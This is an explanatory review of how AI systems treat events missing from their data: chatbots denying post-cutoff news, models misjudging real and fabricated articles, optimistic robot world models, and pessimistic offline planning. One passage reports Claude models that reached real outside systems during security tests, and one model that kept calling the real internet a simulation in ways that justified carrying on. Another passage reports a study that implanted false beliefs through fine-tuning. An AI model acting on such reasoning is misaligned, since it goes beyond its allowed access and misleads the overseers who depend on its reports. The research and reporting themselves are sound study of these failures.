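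Children, like the models, can distinguish more than their answers show. They take longer to judge improbable events than impossible ones and find improbable events easier to picture, even when they say neither kind could happen. The order in which OLMo-7B learned the categories also resembles children's development, since children too are late to separate the improbable from the impossible. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the two processes as parallel, because training a model differs from raising a child in many ways.

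The comparison also fails because lack of experience doesn't fully explain children's judgments. Children accept that someone could draw the only red marble from a bag with ten blue ones, so low probability alone doesn't lead them to call an event impossible. It may help that they can see the red marble in that task. They also call some familiar things impossible. In one experiment, many of the younger children said it was impossible to lie to a parent, although children of that age commonly do it.

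## Why do chatbots deny real events that came after their training?

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. People use the model for months or years after that, so they regularly ask it about events missing from its data. An accurate reply would be that it has no record of the event, but some chatbots have replied that the event did not happen.

### Maduro's capture and the year 2025

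On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Donald Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both an invasion and a capture. The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also rejected the premise, adding that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

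A lot of false material about the raid circulated. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some widely shared pictures to Google's image tools. But the White House had confirmed the capture itself.

In the other well-known case, a model denied the current year. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his post saying that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". Its training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery, then accepted the date and apologised once it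 could look things up.

### "I have no record" and "it did not happen"

The Washington Post asked several chatbots about the July 2024 shooting at a Trump rally in Pennsylvania five hours after it happened. According to Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*, ChatGPT said that rumours of an assassination attempt were misinformation, while Meta AI said that it had nothing credible about one. Neither answer was much help, but Meta AI's only described the information it had, without claiming that no attempt had happened.

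How strongly a missing record counts against an event depends on how likely the event was to be recorded if it happened. If US forces had captured a president in 2019, thousands of articles would have mentioned it by 2024, so a model that found no mention of it in its training data has good grounds for saying that it did not happen. Data that ends in September 2024 could not mention a capture in January 2026, so the lack of any mention does not change the odds that it happened. The same is true of the near-slips that nobody in the warehouse records.

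To tell these situations apart, a model needs to know its own cutoff and today's date. If it assumes the year is 2024, it will treat its lack of records from 2025 as evidence that events from that year did not happen. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models' sense of the current date with questions such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Models with supervised fine-tuning declined to answer 54% of the time and invented an answer 5% of the time. When they did answer, their answers implied years closer to the cutoff than the answers of models without this training did. Training can evidently teach a model to decline, but an answer that was right at the cutoff may be wrong a year later.

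Odds that stay the same can still be low, since foreign armies rarely capture sitting presidents. But a question about such an event is evidence that it happened. Suppose the chance of this capture in the 15 months after the cutoff was one in 1,000, and that people are 1,000 times as likely to ask about it if it has happened. Someone who receives the question should put the probability at about 50%. Surprising events are also common as a group. Of 1,000 events that each have a 1% chance of happening in the year after the cutoff, about ten will happen, and the model's training data doesn't show which ones.

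### How models judge news they cannot check

Current models are bad at telling real events from invented ones when the events come after their training cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of forecasting systems that search for news and then use a language model to predict, for example, a share price or an election result. They collected genuine news from several two-week periods in 2026 and cut it into 220-word passages. For each forecasting question, an AI model that was not being tested wrote a fake report of an invented event, such as a $2.5 billion fine against Disney.

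The researchers first checked that the five models they tested knew nothing about these periods. Without a search, every model answered "unknown" about all of roughly 20 dated events from 2026, but could answer questions about four earlier events. So these models can report that they have no record of an event, at least when asked this way.

Four of the models then judged 975 passages one at a time, 195 fake and 780 genuine. The prompt included the current date, a note to expect dates up to that day, and a question about whether the passage was fabricated.

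| Model | Fakes flagged as fabricated | Genuine passages flagged as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

On average, the models flagged 98% of the fakes and 46% of the genuine passages. Because there were four genuine passages for every fake, only about 35% of the flagged passages were fakes. In an archive where one passage in 100 is fake, that figure would be about 2%.

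Zhang and Stadie explain that a model cannot check events after its cutoff, so true and invented news look alike to it. The models still picked up some differences, and when told that exactly one of five passages was fake, they identified it 94% of the time. They could rank passages by how suspicious they looked, but without that hint, their threshold for calling one fabricated was far too low.

The flags seem to depend more on how a story reads than on whether it is true. The researchers also took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each. Three of the models, used as a filter, removed 35% of these altered articles, 34% of genuine passages and 99.7% of wholly invented articles.

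The prompt asked whether a passage was fabricated and allowed only "true" or "false" as an answer. A model that couldn't tell had to guess, so the 46% probably overstates how often these models would call genuine news fake if they could say they didn't know. ChatGPT had no such restriction when it denied Maduro's capture.

### Why the forecasts still relied on the fakes

The same models readily used the fake articles when asked to forecast. Zhang and Stadie put one fake at the top of five passages and compared the new forecast with the original. When the original forecast contradicted the fake, adding the fake reversed the forecast in 82% of cases for shares and 74% for yes/no questions about sports, politics and economic figures. Rerunning the share forecasts without the fake reversed 17% of them. A genuine article in the same position changed decisions about a third as often as a fake did.

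The researchers also had a model read the written reasons for each forecast. Among systems that searched once and forecast once, 95% of the forecasts gave the invented event as a reason, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it was real. The forecasting prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable, but it also included an instruction to always give a number, and no step required the model to judge whether each passage was genuine. The models mostly expressed suspicion only when prompted for it.

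When doubts arose, they seldom changed the forecast. In the researchers' copy of the AIA Forecaster, a commercial system, ten AI agents each make a forecast and a supervising model reviews them. In 29% of runs, the supervisor noted that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But it could replace the agents' average forecast only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

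### False alarms on older news

Models also mistake genuine news from well before their cutoffs for fake news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine articles from a dataset published in 2020 and asked whether each was real or fake. The models saw only the text and could not search. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling stories fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for politics or crime, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

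Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made little consistent difference. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or dismissed entertainment journalism as a weaker source. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms without detectably reducing the share of fakes it caught. The same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2.

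This experiment shows that a knowledge cutoff can't be the only reason models call true stories fake. It doesn't measure how models treat unlikely events, because entertainment stories aren't necessarily surprising.

### Possible causes

The Tow Center blames the product more than the model. On 5 January, two days after the raid, its researchers put Wired's question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the earlier version of the question had not triggered a search. Chatbots use automatic rules to decide when to search, because searches cost money and slow down the reply. In the developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users reported a similar difference between Google's developer tool, where the model kept giving the wrong year, and the consumer app, where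 it could look up the date and gave the right one.

The lack of search explains why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it denied the news instead of saying that it didn't know. Search also doesn't always remove the problem. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, with search switched on. When asked who led the US Department of War, it found and gave the right answer. But its displayed reasoning described the search results, which carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term, as looking like "alternate reality or satire". In other examples, the reasoning treated real results as simulated or suggested that someone was running a test. The final answers were nearly always sensible.

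A reader of that post wondered whether this was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation. Attackers often try to take control of a chatbot with strange claims about its situation, so a developer may train it to distrust such claims. This would fit the accusations against Karpathy. A defence against abuse also seems to have contributed to Perplexity's error, although that defence was in the product rather than in the model's training. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so given it less computing power. However, fake articles easily changed the forecasts, which suggests that current models have no general resistance to false claims.

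Models may also learn to expect fiction because developers often train and test them in made-up situations. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when a writer asked the model to edit a factual newsletter about AI in 2025, its reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario". Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, show that training on invented material can affect a model's sense of what is real. They fine-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 AI-written documents that treated one false fact as true. These copies became much worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, although their scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests barely changed. Another copy kept most of this ability after training on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of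 them false, with each document labelled with its fact. The experiment doesn't show that such training makes models mistake real events for fiction, and there is no public evidence that Google trained Gemini 3 in this way.

A case at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looks similar but is harder to attribute to missing data. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore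 recognise such evidence, but during the task it tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It also concluded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from their statements alone.

Finally, a model may deny an event because it gives the event a very low prior probability. This could explain the denial of Maduro's capture, and language models do tend to assign lower probabilities to sentences about improbable events. A low prior can't explain the dispute about the date, because it isn't surprising for people to use a model a year after its training data ends. Gemini 3 also changed its answer after a search, so the probability it assigned wasn't fixed at zero.

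### How to tell the causes apart

More than one of these causes could be at work in the same denial, but each predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| No web search | Denials disappear whenever a search runs |
| Training to resist manipulation | Denials are more common when a user makes the claim than when a search returns it |
| Training on invented scenarios | The model calls even dull news fictional or simulated if its date is after the cutoff |
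| A prior against surprising claims | Denials become more common as events become more surprising, even when the date stays the same |

An experiment could present a model with real events from after its training cutoff, some ordinary and some startling, and vary whether the model can search, whether it is given the date and who makes the claim. It should also include invented events, because otherwise a model that accepts every claim would appear to do well. The model should be allowed to answer that it has no record of the event. Developers could also run the test on copies of a model saved before and after each stage of training.

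Asking the model for its reasons may also help explain its denials. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 800 false claims about eight events after its cutoff and named the basis for each verdict: specific facts, general knowledge, resemblance to a known conspiracy theory, or nothing reliable. If a model said it denied true claims because they resembled conspiracy theories, this would suggest that the denials come from a defence against misinformation.

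But a model may describe its own knowledge wrongly. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 dated facts to compare whether a model can pick out the right answer with whether it claims to know it, testing each separately. A model could understate its knowledge as well as overstate it, so even "I have no record" needs checking.

### Web search as a remedy

A web search can supply the missing record, but only if the product runs one. CJR argues that a company that advertises live search is selling a defective product if a plain question about current events doesn't trigger a search. Searching for every question would be slow and expensive. A narrower rule would require a search before the chatbot denies any event that could have happened after its training cutoff, since its training data can't rule the event out.

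The chatbot must then interpret the search results fairly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, warn that a model's first impression of a story may influence how it interprets the evidence it finds later. Their system therefore uses one language model to examine the video and another to search the web, and a small third model combines their outputs. On two collections of videos, it was 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the next-best system. These are overall scores, so they don't show how much separating the two tasks helped or whether it reduced false alarms on genuine news.

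Search can also expose chatbots to fake news. When Zhang and Stadie added a single fake article to the archive, their copies of two commercial forecasting systems found it in about 90% of runs because they searched thoroughly. A simpler system that searched once found it in 17%. Removing every passage that a model flagged as fabricated cut the share of reversed forecasts from 74% to 23%. But this filter also discarded 34% of genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers had chosen for comparison.

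Zhang and Stadie suggest requiring confirmation from several independent sources. This could exclude genuine news, since the first report of a real event may have only one source, but nobody has measured how much. In such cases, a chatbot can pass on the report and name its source. The models that Sutradhar and Roger trained did something similar without being asked. When a supposed fact was dated after the cutoff, they tended to attribute it to the prompt instead of presenting it as their own knowledge.

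In the first minutes after an event, few people have published anything about it, so even a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that it didn't happen. The chatbot can then say that it found no reports and state when it searched.

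## Why do robot world models predict success when an action fails?

Before a robot drives up a ramp or picks up a cup, its software can use a world model to predict the result. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term for models that respond to actions, which excludes programs that only generate plausible video. These action-conditioned models take recent camera images and a planned sequence of movements, and usually generate a video of the predicted result. Some also give a value, a score that should be higher when the task is going to succeed.

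Many robot world models predict success for movements that would fail. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan et al., 2026) describes a typical case in which the gripper misses an object but the object still rises with it in the predicted video. A developer who tests a control program in such a model will think the program works better than it does.

### Training on successes

Most robot recordings, like the warehouse log, come from skilled people and contain few failures. They show many cups rising in closed grippers but few staying on the table after a missed grasp.

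In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained one copy of a video model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of a robot playing with objects by itself. A separate AI system kept proposing tasks for the robot in varied wording, which made its behaviour less predictable and produced more slips and collisions. Compared with training on demonstrations, training on play reduced the visual error of the predictions by about 2% for successful grasps, but by nearly 18% for missed grasps and 13% for slips.

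### How a model can fit the data and ignore the action

Xu and colleagues give a short proof that success at fitting the data need not involve the action at all. Suppose that in each situation x, the data contain only one action, π(x). Take any model f(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the situation and the action. Now define a second model that looks only at the situation:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

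In every recorded example the action was π(x), so both models make the same prediction and have the same training loss. Training therefore does not favor the model that uses the action.

For example, a model that always predicts "the trip goes well" fits the warehouse log perfectly, but it also predicts that a wet crossing will go well.

The proof shows that a model can ignore the action without increasing its training loss, but not that a trained network will ignore it. A network may learn from related situations that actions matter, and real demonstrators don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

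Xu and colleagues also show what kind of data would make ignoring the action costly. Suppose the data include two actions from the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, p. Its total loss on the pair is

−ln p − ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 50%, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

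### Altering actions and running them

Xu and colleagues examined four released models: three versions of Cosmos Policy, which controls a robot and predicts videos and values, and Ctrl-World, which predicts videos. For one version of Cosmos Policy, they froze the planned movements, reversed them or opened both grippers, and the predicted values changed by less than 0.01. The team didn't run these altered plans, but a robot that stops moving should be less likely to finish its task.

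The team's repair method, CureWM, trains a model on altered versions of successful demonstrations. Each version keeps the opening movements and changes what follows. The six kinds of alteration come from a test in *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026): overshooting the object, letting it slip while carrying it, shaking during contact, gripping too weakly, releasing too early and tilting the wrist. Each has several levels of severity. The researchers run every version from the original starting point, and these counterfactual replays show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

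The team added 822 replays with altered actions to the training data for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and 580 of them still succeeded. Assuming that altered actions fail, instead of running them, would have mislabelled 71% of the replays.

The main test used ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 484 failed replays and 1,196 successful ones. The researchers counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They also measured AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

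| Result on LIBERO-Goal | More training on the official data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism (failing actions predicted to succeed) | 80% | 30% |
| False alarms (successful actions predicted to fail) | 31% | 38% |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Average value of successful actions minus failing ones | 0.003 | 0.282 |

Before the repair, the values were useless for telling which actions would fail. The training data included failures (300 of the 2,000 official recordings), so their absence was not the cause. Training on those 300 more often left the model's optimism at 78%.

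The 30% figure came from the best of four CureWM training runs, and the others ended between 38% and 43%. The repair also worked better for some mistakes than others. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of false alarms nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%.

### Why low optimism can be misleading

A model that predicts failure for every action has zero optimism, but it can't tell good actions from bad ones. The models came close to this on another group of tasks, LIBERO-10. Optimism was 2.5% both with and without CureWM, but the models also predicted failure for about 99% of the actions that succeeded, and AUROC was 0.49. The cause may be the way Cosmos Policy calculates values, which are lower when more steps remain. In a long task, even a good action can score below 0.5.

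Bad labels can produce the same illusion. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 replays as failures, including the 580 successes, optimism on the failures used in training fell to 10%, compared with 17% for CureWM on the same failures. But the model had mostly become pessimistic, as the average value of successful actions had dropped to 0.147. On new failures, its optimism was 58%.

### Counterfactual failures compared with fresh ones

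Instead of altering demonstrations, researchers can let the robot work and record its failures. This is slow when the robot rarely fails. Xu and colleagues ran 8,000 simulated attempts to get 238 failures, and 62% of those came from two of the ten tasks. They then compared training on 140 of these failures with training on 140 counterfactual ones, keeping the number of failures per task, the successful replays and the length of training the same.

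| Added failures | Optimism | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| 140 fresh failures | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| 140 counterfactual failures | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

Fresh failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions by similar amounts, so the model seems to have learned that failure is more common, but very little about which actions cause it. Counterfactual failures, by contrast, mainly lowered the values of failing actions.

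The proof about pairs suggests a reason. A counterfactual failure begins exactly like a success, so the model has to use the later movements to tell them apart. About half of the fresh failures also had a successful attempt from the same starting point, but none began with the same movement. A model could therefore distinguish these attempts without using the later movements.

However, the comparison favoured counterfactual failures, because the researchers altered the test actions in the same six ways as the training actions. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. Xu and colleagues don't conclude that fresh failures are ineffective in general.

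### Results on a physical arm

The team also applied the fix to a world model for a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. Ctrl-World doesn't produce values, so they checked whether the last predicted image was closer to a recorded success or to a recorded failure. In two tests with 15 failing actions each, a model trained further only on successes predicted an image closer to success for 27 of the 30 actions. CureWM reduced that number to 10.

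The image measure overcounts predicted successes. Three volunteers watched both models' predictions for the first 15 failing actions without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 predictions from the unrepaired model, while the image measure had counted 13. They saw success in none of the predictions from the repaired model, CureWM, compared with 6 by the image measure. Both sets of counts indicate that the repair helped.

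The benefit of training on failures didn't carry over to other objects. Training on failures with the cup didn't help when the arm later had to pick up a cube, while training on failures with the cube helped slightly.

Better predictions also don't guarantee better control. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict and to act, so training on failed examples can teach it bad movements. After 5,000 training steps on grasping failures in a simulated kitchen, its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. After 20,000 steps, it had recovered to 26. Using the repaired values to choose among several possible actions did not clearly improve the robot's success rate.

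### What other models learn from failures

Results from a surgical robot also suggest that training only on successes makes a world model overestimate success. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) built a world model for testing programs that handle needles and tie knots on a practice pad, and compared each program's success rate in the model with its rate on the real robot. The model overestimated the real rate by an average of 32.5 percentage points when trained only on successes, and by 14.0 points when also trained on failures.

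The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But adding the failures also gave the second version more data, and the researchers didn't test whether adding the same number of successes would have helped. Even the second version sometimes showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. Less often, it made the opposite mistake and showed a needle falling from a perfect grasp.

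In *ProWorld*, Wang and colleagues added failures from a simulator to the training data and compared predicted with real success rates for 12 combinations of program and task. According to the lines they fitted, the model would predict a success rate of about 26% for a program that really succeeds 10% of the time, or 19% if trained with the added failures. It would slightly underestimate a program that really succeeds 90% of the time, with or without the added failures. The overestimation therefore mostly affects bad programs, the ones a developer most needs to detect.

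More training on successes can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues tested a world model called DreamDojo before and after additional training on recordings of a humanoid robot succeeding at tasks. After this training, the two-billion-parameter version showed 92% of normal tasks being completed, up from 14%. But when the actions should have led to failure, it showed failure in 23% of cases, down from 49%. The 14-billion-parameter version showed failure in only 13% of such cases both before and after the training.

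Across the 12 model configurations in *MiraBench*, this share ranged from 13% to 87%, so all of them were optimistic to some extent. The scores are hard to compare, though, because the models received different inputs. Half received joint movements and had to predict the failure from those. The other half received written instructions, some of which described the failure, for example by stating that the robot releases the object before reaching its destination.

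Yang and colleagues also assumed that their altered actions would always fail. When Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of alteration on LIBERO-Goal, 71% of the test replays succeeded. The robots and the severity of the alterations differed, so that figure doesn't apply directly to *MiraBench*. But some predictions that *MiraBench* counts as optimistic may have been correct.

### Failing at the right stage and for the right reason

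A model can predict the right number of failures and still be wrong about how they happen. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot control programs in seven world models and compared the results with those from a conventional simulator. Their main test covered 20 two-armed tasks and five programs. Experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one.

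The models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Rerunning the simulator gave a difference of only 6 points, so chance explains little of the models' error.

The models were even worse at showing where in a task each program tends to fail. For each stage, the researchers correlated the five programs' failure rates in the model with their failure rates in the simulator. The models' average correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for a rerun of the simulator. The model that best predicted overall success rates, with a correlation of 0.60, scored only 0.05 on this measure.

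For example, one program had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to fix the placing step instead of the grasp.

The researchers also looked for small changes in a scene that make a program much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a program's success rate from 100% to zero. Four models predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. This is partly because the researchers picked pairs where the simulator showed a large change, so a model that was merely inaccurate would usually predict a smaller one.

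### Is failure impossible, or is the action ignored?

A model that predicts success when an action fails could be giving failure almost no probability, whatever the robot does. It could also be ignoring the action and predicting what usually happens in that situation. When the training data contain only successes, both explanations lead to the same predicted video.

The values from Cosmos Policy fit the second explanation better. Before the repair, the model predicted failure for 20% of the failing actions on LIBERO-Goal and 31% of the successful ones. It could predict failure, but its predictions were almost unrelated to which actions failed. On LIBERO-10 it predicted failure nearly all the time. The models in *WorldFailBench* could also show failures. In the block task, the program failed at a known stage in 76% to 100% of the models' runs, compared with 88% of the simulator's.

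Predicted videos show the gripper and the object separately, which a single value can't. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately five pretrained models predicted the motion of each, compared with a baseline that repeats the first image, so nothing moves. Cosmos3 Nano's error was 38% lower than the baseline's for the gripper but only 3% lower for the object. It used the action to predict how the gripper would move, but was poor at predicting what the gripper would do to the object. Two of the other models did slightly worse than the baseline on both, which is closer to not using the action at all.

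In these tests, the models typically erred by predicting that an object would stay near its starting position when the gripper should have pushed or turned it. This error differs from predicting success, although both predictions leave out the accident.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, found an even clearer separation between following commands and predicting their effects on objects. They scored how closely the predicted arm followed the commanded path, with 1 as a perfect match. Before repair, their model scored 0.87 on both recorded and altered movements, so it was responding to the changes. Yet human judges found physically implausible contact in 48% of its predictions for altered movements, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. The model had learned how commands move the arm, but not what happens to an object when the grasp is slightly off, which demonstrations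 leave out.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could take the action into account and still predict success if it multiplies a strong expectation of success, based on the scene, by weaker evidence from the action. Suppose the scene alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure, and a badly aimed grasp shifts the odds toward failure by a factor of 20. Success is then still about five times as likely as failure, so most generated videos will show success even though the model uses the action and treats failure as possible.

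These explanations call for different training data. If a model merely underestimates how often things fail, any representative set of failures should help. If it ignores the action, it needs successes and failures from the same situation, which may be why counterfactual failures worked better than fresh ones. If it hasn't learned how contact works, it needs examples of objects being pushed, tilted and dropped.

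Zhao and colleagues created such examples by shifting, rotating or mistiming grasps in a simulator. Adding these examples and focusing training on the objects and points of contact reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28%, and by 35% for objects absent from the added data. Examples of failed contact worked best for teaching how objects react, and examples of successful holding for teaching that a held object stays in the gripper. The same training increased DreamDojo's object error by about 21%, so the benefit depends on the model.

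Li and colleagues reduced implausible contact from 48% to 6% without recording any new failures. They had people mark visible defects in thousands of generated videos, trained a second model to detect such defects, and used its scores to train the world model on altered movements. This method can teach a model that a cup doesn't rise by itself, but it can't reliably teach whether a weak grip will hold, because a video of the cup staying in the gripper and one of it slipping out may look equally plausible.

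Researchers could test whether a model gives failure a low probability or practically none by generating many videos for the same failing action and counting the failures. If 300 videos contained none, the failure probability could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. They would also need to repeat the test with an action that succeeds from the same starting point. If failures were equally common for both actions, the model's predictions would not reflect the difference between them.

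## How should a planner treat transitions missing from its data?

A planner compares actions by predicting where each one leads and adding up the rewards or penalties along the way. In offline reinforcement learning, it must do this from a fixed dataset of past transitions, without trying any actions itself. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that this is useful in fields such as medicine and education, where nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students and experiments can harm them, but hospitals and schools can log their normal work.

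A log can lack an action or an outcome. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the log records action a in state s. Crossing the ramp in the wet has N(s, a) = 0, so it is an untried action. Crossing in the dry has N(s, a) = 300, and none of those crossings led to a slip, so a slip is an unseen outcome of a tried action. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the slip rate for the dry ramp but no bound for the wet ramp.

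### Three ways to fill in an untried action

The usual estimate of a transition's probability is the number of times it occurred divided by N(s, a). For an untried action this is 0/0, so the programmer has to choose a convention.

One convention treats every possible next state as equally likely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this, but only to make the probabilities add up to one, and a later step of its method overrides the guess. Used alone, the convention would make decisions depend on how finely the programmer divides the world into states. Suppose a slip loses 1,000 minutes of work and the detour takes five extra minutes. If the model has two possible next states, "top" and "slip", a wet crossing has an expected loss of 500 minutes and the planner chooses the detour. If the model has 1,000 possible next states, one of which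 is a slip, the expected loss is one minute and the planner crosses.

Another convention is to assume the best. R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, assigns the highest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough. The planner then tries the action, and observed results replace the assumed reward. This works well when mistakes do little harm and the planner can learn from them. A planner with only a fixed log would send the robot up the wet ramp because nobody had tried it, and could not correct the plan.

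The third convention is to assume the worst, which researchers call pessimism. Most of the recent theory of offline planning uses some version of it, because planners without it are often accidentally optimistic.

### How an untried action gets an inflated value

Q-learning, a common method, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The value estimates the total future reward from taking that action. For every recorded transition from s to s' with reward r, the method moves Q(s, a) towards

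r + γ × max Q(s', a')

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum covers every action a' available in the next state, including actions that nobody has tried there. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that such actions can receive.

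If the planner stores its values in a table, an untried action keeps its initial value because no transition in the log updates it. Suppose the robot's reward is −1 for each minute lost, and all values start at zero. As the planner learns from the log, the value of the detour falls to −5 while the value of a wet crossing stays at 0, so the planner prefers the crossing. If all rewards were positive, the same initial value would make the untried action look like the worst choice.

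A neural network estimates the value of an untried action from similar ones, so its estimate can be too high or too low. Taking the maximum of these estimates tends to select one that is too high. Suppose a state has 20 untried actions, each with a true value of zero, and the network's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 19 minutes too high on average. The update formula then passes this error on to the states that lead to this one.

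Fujimoto and his co-authors tested this on a simulated hopping robot, using DDPG, a standard algorithm. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million steps by an expert. It soon began to prefer actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result for Atari games, where the algorithms of the time did worse than the policy that produced their data.

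A planner that can act will try an overvalued action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this correction never happens with a fixed dataset. Missing transitions can therefore make a planner too confident in an action as well as too sure that an outcome can't happen. Both errors can occur together on the wet ramp, where a network that has only seen dry crossings go well may expect wet ones to go equally well.

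One remedy is to restrict the planner to actions like those in its data. A network learns which actions people took in each state and proposes similar ones. The planner adjusts these proposals slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If an action taken in a given state always has the same result, a simpler version of this method provably does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any state in that data.

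### Lower confidence bounds

A single lucky result can also inflate an action's estimated value. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, a good one worth 1 on average and a bad one worth 0, where each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains many examples of the good action and one of the bad action. A planner that picks the action with the higher average in the log will choose the bad one with a probability of at least 7.5%, however many examples of the good one it has. For a large log, the actual probability is about 16%.

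The remedy is to score each action by a lower confidence bound, which is its average result minus a penalty for uncertainty. If A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance of error, the penalty for an action with N examples is

√(2 ln(4A/δ)/N)

With two actions and δ = 5%, the penalty is 0.18 for the good action, which has 300 examples, and 3.19 for the bad action, which has one. The bad action now scores higher only if its one result is above about 4, which has a chance of roughly one in 30,000.

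For plans with many steps, Chen and his co-authors build the penalty into the calculation of values. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and repeat the update

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P̂(s' | s, a) V(s') − b(s, a), 0 }

where P̂ is the transition probability estimated from the log, V(s') is the value of the best action in the next state, and b(s, a) is the penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). For an untried action, they set it slightly above 1/(1 − γ), the highest total reward that anyone could collect. The result before the final step is then always negative, so the action gets a value of 0, the lowest possible. The equal probabilities that filled the gap in P̂ make no difference.

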